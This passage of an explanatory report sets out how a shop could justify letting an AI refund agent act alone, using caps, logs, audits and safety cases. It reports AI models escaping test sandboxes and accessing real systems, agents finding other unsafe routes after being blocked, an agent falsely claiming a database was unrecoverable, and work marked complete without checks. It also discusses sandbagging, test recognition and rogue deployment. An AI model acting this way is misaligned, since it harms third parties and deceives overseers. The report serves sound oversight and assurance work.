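The agent never holds the authorities' signing keys, so it can't forge a confirmation. It also can't reuse one from an earlier request. In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, an agent can release new software only if the automated tests have passed, at least two people have approved the code, and a security scan has found no serious flaws. For a refund, the courier could confirm that the parcel is lost, and the order system could confirm that nobody has already refunded it.

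The owner then needs less evidence about the agent's honesty or judgement, but more about the courier's records. A signature shows who confirmed a fact, but the fact can still be wrong. It can also change between the check and the action, which is why each confirmation expires. The policy may be incomplete too. If a prescription policy requires a check for drug interactions but not for kidney function, an agent can renew a harmful prescription even with every required confirmation. The scheme also does not stop an agent from reaching a harmful goal through a series of permitted actions.

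In He and Yu's design, several checkers judge the same request, since one may apply the written rule correctly but rely on out-of-date information. The design treats the agent as untrusted but assumes that nobody has compromised the system that checks it. The protection fails if that assumption is wrong, so an owner who adopts the design would need evidence that the assumption holds.

### Combining guarantees from several layers

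Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot asked to visit three rooms and bring water if a resident needs it.

- **The user layer** checks the plan before the robot looks at its surroundings. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water or enters a room during rest hours.
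- **The operational layer** checks whether current conditions are ones in which the robot may act, and how much freedom it should have. It blocks the visit to one room because a clinical procedure is under way there.
- **The functional layer** controls the robot while it moves. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm.

Each layer assumes that something is true and guarantees something else with a stated probability. The user layer's guarantee, that the plan is authorised, is what the operational layer assumes, and the operational layer's guarantee is what the functional layer assumes. The probability that the whole task is safe is then

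P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O),

where U, O and F mean that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. If each of the three factors is 99%, the result is 97.0%, so about 30 tasks in 1,000 would break at least one guarantee. The layers don't back each other up, because each covers a different danger. A perfect arm controller can't make up for a plan that sends the robot into the wrong room.

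The approach would let the owner test each layer separately and see which one most needs improvement. For refunds, the layers might check that the policy allows the payment, that the order system is working and up to date, and that the payment stays within the caps. But Bensalem and colleagues developed the idea for physical movement, so the third layer would do less in a shop.

They present the formula as a target for certification and say that nobody can yet use it to certify a real agent. The steps in an agent's run depend on one another, so the usual statistics for independent trials don't apply. The probabilities can drift as conditions change and have to be estimated again whenever the model changes. The framework also covers only one agent at a time, so it offers no guarantee about what agents tell one another.

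### What blocking an action doesn't solve

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviewed 38 studies on how to state safety rules for agents, check plans against them and enforce them. It found no method that rejects every unsafe plan, accepts every safe one, handles large tasks, captures what people meant by the rules and still lets the agent do its job. Runtime monitoring was the most mature form of enforcement, and in one study of household agents it reduced unsafe actions by 65%. But its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences, not whole tasks.

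Writing the rule correctly is difficult. On one benchmark, language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language with the right meaning 25% to 34% of the time. A shop that has a model turn its refund policy into code could end up with a gate that reliably enforces the wrong policy.

In a study using τ-bench, the customer service benchmark described earlier, enforcement blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. A refund agent could similarly try a different order number after the payment tool rejects the first. The shop owner should therefore send a blocked claim to the clerk instead of letting the agent keep trying, and count both the claims the agent completes correctly within the rules and the actions the gate blocks.

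This result comes from one study, and Dantas and colleagues rate seven of their nine main claims at the lowest level of certainty. When they repeated their search to check it, they found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed. Further research could change the exact percentages a good deal, but the distinction between blocking an unsafe action and finishing a task safely will still matter.

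### Testing the limits themselves

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The tests were supposed to run in isolation, and the prompts told the models that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests knew. The models ran without the released versions' safeguards, which was reasonable only if the isolation worked.

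Detection was slow. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August after its first search of about 141,000 test runs had missed it. A worst-case calculation that assumed detection within a day would have been wrong by months.

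Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked. It also blames the models, which tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and took harmful actions to finish their task. These explanations are compatible, because working isolation would have contained the models' poor judgement, and better judgement would have reduced the harm when the isolation failed.

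Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now requires testers to verify the environment's isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model look for weaknesses in it beforehand under close supervision. A monitor can block actions in real time. Prompts used to say that the model had no internet access, but now they must tell it not to use the internet. That instruction still applies if the isolation fails, whereas the old wording became false and encouraged the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

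A second layer helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. If the failures are independent, isolation that fails in 1 test in 100 and a monitor that misses 1 harmful action in 10 will fail together in 1 test in 1,000. But the failures may not be independent. When Anthropic ran new monitors over the old records, one type would have missed the most serious incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

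Checking the configuration would also not have stopped OpenAI's models, which broke out of a properly sealed environment through an unknown flaw. A limit is only reliable if the model can't defeat it, so a more capable model calls for stronger evidence that the limit will hold. If the $50 rule runs on the payment company's computers, it may be equally safe from both versions of the refund agent. If it runs on the shop's own server, the frontier version is more likely to find a way around it.

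The owner can test most of the shop's limits in an afternoon, and should repeat the tests after any change to the tools. In a test copy of the payment system, the tool should reject a refund of $50.01, the day's 1,201st refund and a second refund on the same order, even when two requests arrive at the same moment. Someone using the agent's login should try to open the payroll and change the caps. Someone should also restore a backup and check that the data is complete.

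The detection time needs its own test. The owner can plant a few wrong refunds and see how long the daily check takes to find them. If the check takes three days, the maximum loss with a cap of 1,200 refunds a day is $180,000, three times the figure in the table.

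## What must be logged, and what does a log prove?

An hourly check on the refund agent can find a fault only if there is a record of what the agent did. If refunds went wrong, the owner would need the same record to identify them and work out whether the agent, the clerk or whoever set the caps was responsible. The record would also help show whether the limits held and whether the agent should keep its permission. Records can be useful months later, as they were when Anthropic discovered in August a security incident from January.

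A programmer looking for a bug can manage with a mostly accurate log, but a customer or an insurer in a dispute with the shop has good reason to ask who wrote the log and whether anything is missing from it.

### What an action record contains

*AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes how agents prove their identity and authority. Its minimum log fields include the agent's identity, the person or system it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the decision to allow or refuse it, and the time. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guides that also call for logging the human authoriser and the data the agent accessed.

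The IETF's list omits the action's arguments, the values that determine its effect, as Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out. Without them, a $5 refund and a $50 refund could produce the same entry. A fuller record for one refund might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | R-48213, also sent to the payment company |
| Agent | Refund agent 3.2, with the exact versions of its model and harness |
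| Authority | The owner's grant of 1 November: refunds of up to $50 on the shop's own orders |
| Policy version | Refund policy 12 |
| Action and arguments | Refund $38 on order 66120 to the original card |
| Facts relied on | Courier's reply C-5519 (parcel lost); no earlier refund on this order |
| Gate's decision | Allowed |
| Times | Requested 14:02:11, allowed 14:02:12, paid 14:02:15 |
| Effect | Payment company's reference P-30977, $38 paid |
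| Validation | Matched to the payment company's record at 15:00 |
| Escalation | None |

Logs for the laptop and frontier versions need the same fields. In the laptop version's log, the agent field should identify the compressed copy of the model, since that is the copy the owner tested.

A log needs separate fields for an agent's request and its effect, because some requested actions never happen. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar, 2026) examined 3,548 requests by a coding agent to edit files and found that 40 (1.1%) never succeeded. A log written at the time of the request would show all 40 as completed edits.

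*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) warns that if the gate allows a refund and its record is then lost, the money leaves without evidence. It is safer to save the request and the decision first, then pay, then add the result. If the computer crashes in between, the log contains a request with no result, and the shop can ask the payment company what happened before trying again. But refunds then have to stop whenever the log isn't working. The owner might accept a few unrecorded $50 refunds instead, but for deleting records it would be better to wait until the log is working again.

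### Six claims and the evidence for them

People often make claims about agents that no record could settle. Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. An auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of the four.

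Zhao applies the method to six common claims, using draft guidance from September 2026.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What stays unprovable |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Versions of the model, tools and controls in the run's records match those in force | That documentation of the model alone covers the system's controls |
| Every external action is logged | A two-way match with an independent record that every such action must reach | That no action bypassed every recorded path |
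| A person approves every external transmission | A separately recorded approval covering each action and its arguments, valid when it ran | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy version in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Compliance with rules about meaning, such as "reveal nothing that identifies a customer" |
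| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and a checkpoint held by another party, plus a comparison with a record the agent doesn't write | That the log is tamper-proof, and that no event escaped both records |
| Our evaluation shows the agent catches excessive permissions | The exact version tested, a repeatable run, and results for each data source against a trivial baseline | That the result carries over to a new deployment |

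Comparing a score with the trivial baseline in the last row can show how much of it required no judgment. On Zhao's benchmark for finding excessive permissions, a set of security rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, but flagging every configuration scored 0.601.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the auditor proves a single violation. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. For example, if the approval log for a refund is lost, the auditor can't determine whether the refund complied, because it may have been approved. Zhao illustrates the method with invented records and hasn't yet tested how well auditors perform with it.

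### Checking that every refund is logged

The shop owner could rewrite "every external action is logged" as "every refund the agent issued in March appears in its log with the right order and amount". The agent's harness writes the log, and the payment company independently records the money paid out. The record number links the log to the payment company's record.

Suppose that on one day the log and the payment record each contain 1,000 refunds, but when the owner matches individual refunds, only 997 appear in both. Three log entries have no payment, perhaps because the payment tool timed out, and those customers are still waiting for their money. Three payments have no log entry. Checking in only one direction, such as looking for a payment to match each log entry, would have missed three of the six discrepancies, and comparing totals would have missed all of them.

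The three unlogged payments contradict the claim only if the agent made them. In a similar example from Zhao, a mail system shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log lists three. The log could have lost an entry, the agent could have sent the fourth email by another route, or a person could have used the same account. The shop can avoid uncertainty about who made the payments by giving the agent a login that nobody else uses.

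Even a perfect match between the log and the card company's records can miss compensation given by other means. If the agent could also email gift card codes, it could compensate a customer without any payment reaching the card company. The owner would have to list every way the agent can give away something of value and find an independent record for each. Another advantage of restricting the agent's tools is that it shortens this list.

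### How hash chains and signatures work

Logs often come with a promise that nobody can alter them unnoticed. The usual method relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one digit of the text gives a completely different fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, builds its log in these steps:

1. The software gives each new entry the next number in the sequence.
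2. It copies the previous entry's fingerprint into the new entry.
3. It calculates the new fingerprint from the previous fingerprint, the number and the entry's contents.
4. To check the log, it recalculates every fingerprint from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

Three refunds might produce the following chain, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Contents | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
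|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 881, $20 | 0000 | 4f2a |
| 2 | Order 882, $50 | 4f2a | b81c |
| 3 | Order 883, $35 | b81c | 09de |

If someone changes the $50 to $5, entry 2 no longer produces b81c, and the check fails. But a forger who controls the whole log can quickly recalculate entry 2 and every entry after it. Khan and Kumar's prototype wrote a chain of 42,398 entries in less than half a second.

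A digital signature makes a log harder to forge. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code for each entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code belongs to that exact text. A forger without the secret key can't sign altered entries. But if the shop keeps the key itself, it can still rewrite its own log. Regularly sending the log's latest fingerprint to somebody outside, such as the shop's accountant, makes this detectable, because a rewritten log won't match the accountant's copy.

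That copy also reveals entries missing from the end of the log. A chain that has lost its newest entries still passes the check, because every remaining link is intact. If the accountant holds the fingerprint of entry 1,000 and the log stops at 990, ten entries are missing. Entries both written and lost since the last copy would go undetected.

These methods protect an entry once it is written, whether or not it is true. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by making a coding agent's harness falsify its own record. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. Its hash chain passed the check all 28 times. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a logging system that also anchors its records on a blockchain, states that completeness is not one of the system's goals.

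### Separating the agent from the evidence

A coding agent can write a patch, write the tests, run them and report that everything passed. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) calls this a polished form of self-attestation. The same misunderstanding can produce both a faulty patch and a test that fails to catch it. An agent that can edit the log could also remove the evidence of its mistake, by accident or otherwise.

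Dykstra recommends checking the agent's work with tests it didn't write, keeping it away from the logging settings and approval rules, and having somebody independent try to disprove its claims. A second model is weak protection if it uses the same prompts, tools and data. The shop can get good evidence from the payment company and the courier because neither takes instructions from the agent.

Dai and colleagues measured how much an outside record helps. They audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. They then carefully altered 115 records and asked people and AI models to find them. The best model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the genuine ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

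Comparing the harness's record with a log kept outside it worked much better. In a test whose rules the researchers had fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records. It also found a real fault in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, which had left some of the model's tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. Nothing in those records showed the gap. The tests covered five coding harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes. The harness could not write to the outside log, and an organization using this method would have to arrange that separation itself.

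An outside log can still contain false information. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the log of messages to and from the model also showed a pass. A separate log of the programs that had run revealed the change in all 11 cases. Likewise, if the shop's order system wrongly lists a parcel as lost and the agent receives that information, even an exact copy of the conversation will contain the error. The shop would need the courier's record to discover it.

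A model's explanation of its action has the same weakness as a log it writes itself, because both are text from the model. The explanation can sound fluent and sincere and still be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could restore the database. In the refund record, "I checked with the courier" is therefore only a claim, while the courier's reply, stored with its reference number, is evidence. Readers easily confuse the two. The AI models in Dai and colleagues' study overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words.

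### How often agents finish without a check

Khan and Kumar's study gives some idea of how often the validation field would be empty in practice. They analysed 45 real sessions with the coding agent in the programming tool VS Code between April and October 2026. The agent edited code in 893 episodes, each running from one human request to the next. They counted an episode as unverified if nothing checked the code after the agent's last edit.

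Their software labelled 224 episodes (25.1%) as unverified. One of the researchers inspected samples of the labels without knowing the expected answers and found some errors in both directions. Correcting for these errors gave an estimate of 23.4% (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). The agent also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing, 186 of them (57.8%) with no check between the edit and the mark.

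All the sessions came from one product and one developer, who is also one of the researchers. The 23.4% could be too high as a measure of neglected work, because the software couldn't detect the developer's manual checks. It could also be too low, because failed checks still counted and the agent ran most of the checks itself. Only 4.5% of the checks were formal tests. An earlier version of the software, which recognised fewer kinds of check, put the unverified share at 42.1%, so the result depends a good deal on what counts as a check. The study supports recording verification separately from completion, but the rate may not apply to other developers, let alone to refunds.

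### What the law and draft standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. Like the Act's other high-risk rules, it will apply in stages from December 2027. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so the shop would keep its log voluntarily. Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. A hospital could comply with it and still be unable to show that a doctor approved a given prescription.

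The American and internet drafts of 2026 add some detail but create no legal duties. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In it, NIST asks how agents could keep tamper-proof logs and how to link their actions to human authorisation, and leaves the answers to a later project. NIST's July draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), covers datasets and models but leaves whole AI systems to future work, so a shop could follow it fully without mentioning the $50 limit or the clerk.

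The IETF drafts come closer to what an auditor needs. *AI-Auth* says that organisations must keep durable, tamper-evident logs from which they can reconstruct what an agent did and under what authority. A working group has since taken over the proposal, and its September version, according to Zhao, says that a confirmation in the agent's own interface isn't an authorisation by itself. So if the clerk clicks "approve" in the agent's chat window, the shop needs a separate system to record the approval, with the order and amount. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture*, proposed in May 2026, would have each participant write its own records and pass on enough context to connect them. It makes independent third-party logging optional, although such logging would do the most to reveal omissions.

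### What records cost

A shop needs little storage for its logs. At 2 kilobytes per record, 1,000 refunds a day would take up about 730 megabytes a year. Khan and Kumar's chained log of about five months' work took up 15 megabytes, a fifth the size of the original transcripts, because it left out the content of messages and files. Complete copies take up more space. Dai and colleagues' outside log, as stored, was 2.78 times the size of the records it checked.

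Privacy is a bigger problem. A customer's message may include a home address or a medical reason for returning something, and agents' logs can also contain passwords. Khan and Kumar found text resembling passwords or access keys in 1,326 raw records across 16 of the 45 sessions, some of it because the agent had repeated it. The AI Act leaves data protection law in force (see the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so a duty to keep logs doesn't permit keeping everything.

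The shop can remove passwords before it writes an entry, and store customers' messages separately from the log. *aiAuthZ* calculates its chain from fingerprints of the content, so an operator can erase old messages and still check the chain. Erasing works less well for short, predictable data such as phone numbers, because someone could recover a number from its fingerprint by trying every possible one. The owner should leave such details out of the log altogether.

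A log also achieves little if nobody acts on it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of the agents' actions, but only four showed an independent check of the result, and one showed a way for affected people to challenge an action. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources with plenty of technical detail, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Still, the imbalance suggests that developers describe logging much more readily than what happens after somebody finds a mistake.

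Software can do the two-way match and pass only the discrepancies to the clerk, since the owner would save no work if the clerk had to read every record. The clerk could then read 30 randomly chosen matched records a day, because a correctly logged refund can still be wrong. If 1% of refunds are wrong, one day's sample has a 26% chance of including at least one of them, and a week's samples have an 88% chance. The sample should also include refused claims, because they leave no payment to match. A customer whose claim is refused needs only the reason, the record number, and the name of a person who can change the decision, rather than the full log.

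## How is the case made for a small model and for a frontier model?

The shop owner now has graded trials, tested caps, a log and a measured miss rate for the clerk, but somebody still has to explain why these justify letting the agent pay refunds unchecked. Safety engineers call this written explanation a safety case. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, borrows the British defence ministry's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that test results or a checklist of good practices are not a safety case, because neither explains why the system is safe enough. They also put the burden of proof on the developer, whose system counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

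### What goes into a safety case

The author of a safety case starts from a top claim and divides it into sub-claims that together imply it. Each sub-claim needs evidence. The author also lists the assumptions behind the argument and the objections that would defeat it, which engineers call defeaters. One branch of the refund agent's case might look like this:

- **Top claim:** The agent can safely issue refunds of up to $50 without prior review.
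- **Sub-claim:** A sudden fault can't cost the shop more than $7,500.
- **Evidence:** In tests, the payment company's system rejected every refund above $50 and the 151st refund in an hour, and the hourly check found every planted fault.
- **Assumption:** The agent can't change the caps.
- **Defeater:** The agent's login also opens the page where the shop sets the caps.

If the defeater is true, the test results are still correct, but they no longer support the sub-claim.

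The top claim is also too vague. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), it should specify the versions of the system and model, the tasks, the tools, the agent's authority and the acceptable risk.

As with separate tests of several action classes, confidence in the whole case falls as sub-claims are added. If the owner is 95% sure of each of five sub-claims, the chance that all five hold could be as low as 75%. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also warns against simply pooling evidence. A thousand clean trials and a month of clean records could both be wrong for the same reason if the same clerk graded both and can't recognise a faked photograph.

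### From nuclear plants to AI companies

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The usual alternative was to follow set design rules, but after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics objected that these didn't push companies to examine the safety of the whole system. Safety cases spread to oil and gas, railways and defence, and in several industries a company now can't get a licence until a regulator has approved its case.

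*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to show that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues worked out many of the practical details that October. Companies have since begun to publish documents of this kind. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic put the risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic followed its pilot with a broader Risk Report in February 2026 and another in August.

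These documents are about catastrophes, but the method also suits smaller harms. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes one approach for both narrow AI and frontier models, with effort in proportion to the risk, which is close to what the shop needs.

### Three kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments by the reason the harm won't happen. In an inability argument, the system couldn't cause the harm even if nothing restrained it. In a control argument, outside measures prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended.

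| Argument | Example for the refund agent | Evidence needed | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't break into the order database | It fails at similar tasks even after training on worked examples | The real route is easier than the test tasks |
| Control | The payment company rejects anything above the caps | Skilled testers try hard to get past the caps and fail | The agent can also send gift cards, which have no cap |
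| Trustworthiness | The agent follows the refund policy although it could break it | Correct decisions on varied, realistic claims | The agent behaves differently when it recognises a test |

Clymer and colleagues expect that developers of very powerful systems will eventually need a fourth kind of safety argument, deference, in which people accept the safety judgements of AI advisers that have already proved trustworthy.

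Showing that a model can't do a task is hard, because the model may fail only for lack of the right instructions or tools. Testers therefore have to train the model on demonstrations of the task and check that it still fails. They also have to show that they are about as good as real attackers at thinking of ways to cause harm.

In its safety case, Google DeepMind argued first that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and second that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) disputed both claims. In 2012, for example, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, which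 took only market access and weak controls, not stealth.

The reviewers considered DeepMind's tests moderate evidence that the model was less stealthy than top humans on the test tasks, but only weak evidence that this would hold in use. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. The reviewers attributed these gaps to the state of the field and praised DeepMind for publishing the case.

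An inability argument also holds only for a limited time, because developers keep trying to make their models more capable. In 2024, AISI considered capability tests sufficient for risks such as irreversible loss of control, since models then lacked the necessary abilities. By 2026, some of these arguments had become weaker. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) found inadequate support for Anthropic's conclusion about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would automate AI research. The model had reached the top of the relevant tests, so the claim that it lacked the ability relied on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a wider study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running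 without people's knowledge.

Once a model can cause the harm in question, the case has to rely on control or trustworthiness. Controls can also fail without anyone noticing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised its assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. A control argument therefore needs regular evidence that the control is still running, as well as evidence that it works.

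### One case for two refund agents

The owner can make the same top claim for the laptop version and the frontier version. The claim is that for the next three months, this exact agent, with these tools, will get at most 0.2% of refunds wrong, and a sudden fault will cost the shop at most $7,500. The tolerances don't depend on the model, because a wrong refund costs the same whichever model issues it.

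| Sub-claim | Evidence for both | More for the laptop version | More for the frontier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.2% of refunds are wrong | 1,497 clean trials, with a check on the grader | Trials on the exact compressed copy; more long and oddly worded claims | Repeats of identical claims; results from the real queue |
| A sudden fault costs at most $7,500 | Tests of both caps and the hourly check | Evidence that nobody can change the caps from the laptop | Determined attempts by skilled testers to get around the caps |
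| The agent can't do other serious harm | A list of everything its login can reach | A check of other files and accounts on the laptop | A longer list of hazards, including programs the agent might write |
| Every refund leaves a record | A two-way match with the payment company | Alerts that the shop sets up itself | The provider's terms on what it stores and monitors |
| The tested agent is the one in use | Version numbers in each log entry | A fingerprint of the model file | Notice from the provider before the model changes |

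The $7,500 limit depends on a control argument, which is nearly identical for the two versions. The 0.2% limit needs a trustworthiness argument, because no cap can stop an ordinary $50 refund to the wrong customer. An inability argument could support the third sub-claim for the laptop version, but the owner would have to test for the inability and retest after any upgrade.

### What the laptop version needs

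The laptop version is most likely to fall short on competence, since small models have done worse on tasks with several steps. If it fails the trials, the owner can narrow the claim, perhaps to refunds of $10 or less on parcels that the courier has confirmed lost, and test the model on those. That would be more honest than looking for a cleverer argument for the original claim.

Compression could lead the owner to test one model and install another. Rounding each parameter to half a byte shrinks the model from 24 gigabytes to 6, so it fits easily on the laptop, but the rounding also changes the model slightly and could change an unknown number of refund decisions. If the 1,497 trials were run on the full model, the owner would have to repeat them on the compressed copy.

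Fine-tuning, such as training the model further on the shop's old claims, raises the same problem. Buhl and colleagues recommend that a safety case state in advance which changes it covers and which need an updated case.

The laptop version also has nobody outside the shop monitoring it. A company that runs a model for many customers can look for misuse and may recognise an attack it has already seen elsewhere. With the laptop, the shop has to set up its own alerts, and an employee with the password could edit the agent's instructions or replace the model.

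But local use makes it easier to confirm that the model is still the one that was tested. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the provider of a hosted model may change it outside the customer's control, so the customer can't assume that the tested system stays fixed. The file on the laptop changes only if somebody changes it, and comparing its fingerprint each morning would reveal any change.

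### What the frontier version needs

A frontier model could find more ways to cause trouble than a small model with the same access. It might exploit a flaw in the payment tool, use a password it finds in a customer's message, or write a program to do something its tools don't allow. The owner has to list such hazards and say what prevents each one.

Developers test for much more serious dangers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. The shop couldn't repeat these tests and has little use for the weapons results. The misalignment results are more relevant, because a model that works around limits in other settings may also do so in a shop.

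Some of the researchers who reviewed DeepMind's case have also considered the customer's side. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a fictional robot maker that wants a frontier agent to write its product code. Such a customer would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, to use as part of its own, but frontier developers don't currently supply one. The robot maker also has to deal with the delay between detecting a problem and responding, the model becoming more capable during the period the case covers, and bad code in products it has already shipped. The shop has a version of each problem, since the agent may keep paying until someone stops it, the provider may release an update, and customers may already have spent the money.

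Without a developer's case to build on, the shop should rely on control wherever it can. If the payment company enforces the caps, the $7,500 limit holds even if the model has fooled all its testers.

The 0.2% limit is more open to doubt, because it depends on the agent treating real claims as it treated test claims. METR (2026) raised this concern in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about the alignment tests, which would be weaker evidence if the model had recognised them as tests.

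Passing a test is weaker evidence that an agent is sound if an unsound agent could recognise the test. Suppose the owner is 90% sure that the agent is sound, and a sound agent passes 99% of the time. A pass raises the owner's confidence to about 98% if an unsound agent would pass only 20% of the time, but to only about 91% if an unsound agent would recognise the test and pass 90% of the time. Trials on the real queue, with the clerk still making the payments, are more informative because they are harder to recognise as tests.

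METR also wrote that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence, but Anthropic couldn't have had it when deciding whether to release the model.

The laptop model might also recognise a test, though a weaker model is probably less likely to. If there is time, the owner should therefore use the same real-queue trials for both models.

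### Who should check the case?

Developers know their systems best, but they also want to release them. The shop owner has a similar conflict of interest, because approving the agent would spare the clerk most of the checking. Someone who doesn't benefit from the decision should therefore read the case, whichever model it covers.

An outside reviewer needs enough information to assess the case properly. The reviewers of DeepMind's case had little contact with the company and had to supply their own definition of severe harm because the published case didn't contain one. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. METR had better access for its March review, including an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report.

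Independence also depends on who decides whether a review happens. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The trust hadn't requested a review of the August report, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Lee and colleagues suggest that government bodies or accredited third parties check whether a case is complete and its evidence authentic. If the law assigned the reviewer, a developer couldn't choose a lenient one. But a public body would also need a common standard. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found that frontier companies define dangerous capabilities so differently that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

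Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies issue autonomy certificates. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which argues that the agent operates at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would then run private tests. If the agent passed, the body would issue a digital certificate that other developers and agents could read. A change to the model, prompts, tools or setting would require a renewal, which could be quicker for minor changes.

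A certificate could assure the shop that an outside supplier's agent will stop and ask before certain actions. It wouldn't show how many refunds the agent gets wrong, because an agent can ask for approval whenever it should and still pay the wrong customers. To justify granting autonomy, the certificate would also have to state the action class and a tested error rate.

Outside review can be expensive. The six DeepMind reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly 620 hours altogether. At $100 an hour, that would cost $62,000, which is what the shop would lose in about 20 months if the agent made the two wrong refunds a day it is allowed. Buhl and colleagues thought the cost of safety cases was bearable for frontier AI partly because only a handful of well-funded companies develop it. A small developer or a shop needs a cheaper option.

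For refunds, a short written case and half a day's review by an accountant who didn't help build the agent would probably be enough, because the caps keep possible losses small. The same applies to the frontier version, unless it has access to more than the laptop version.

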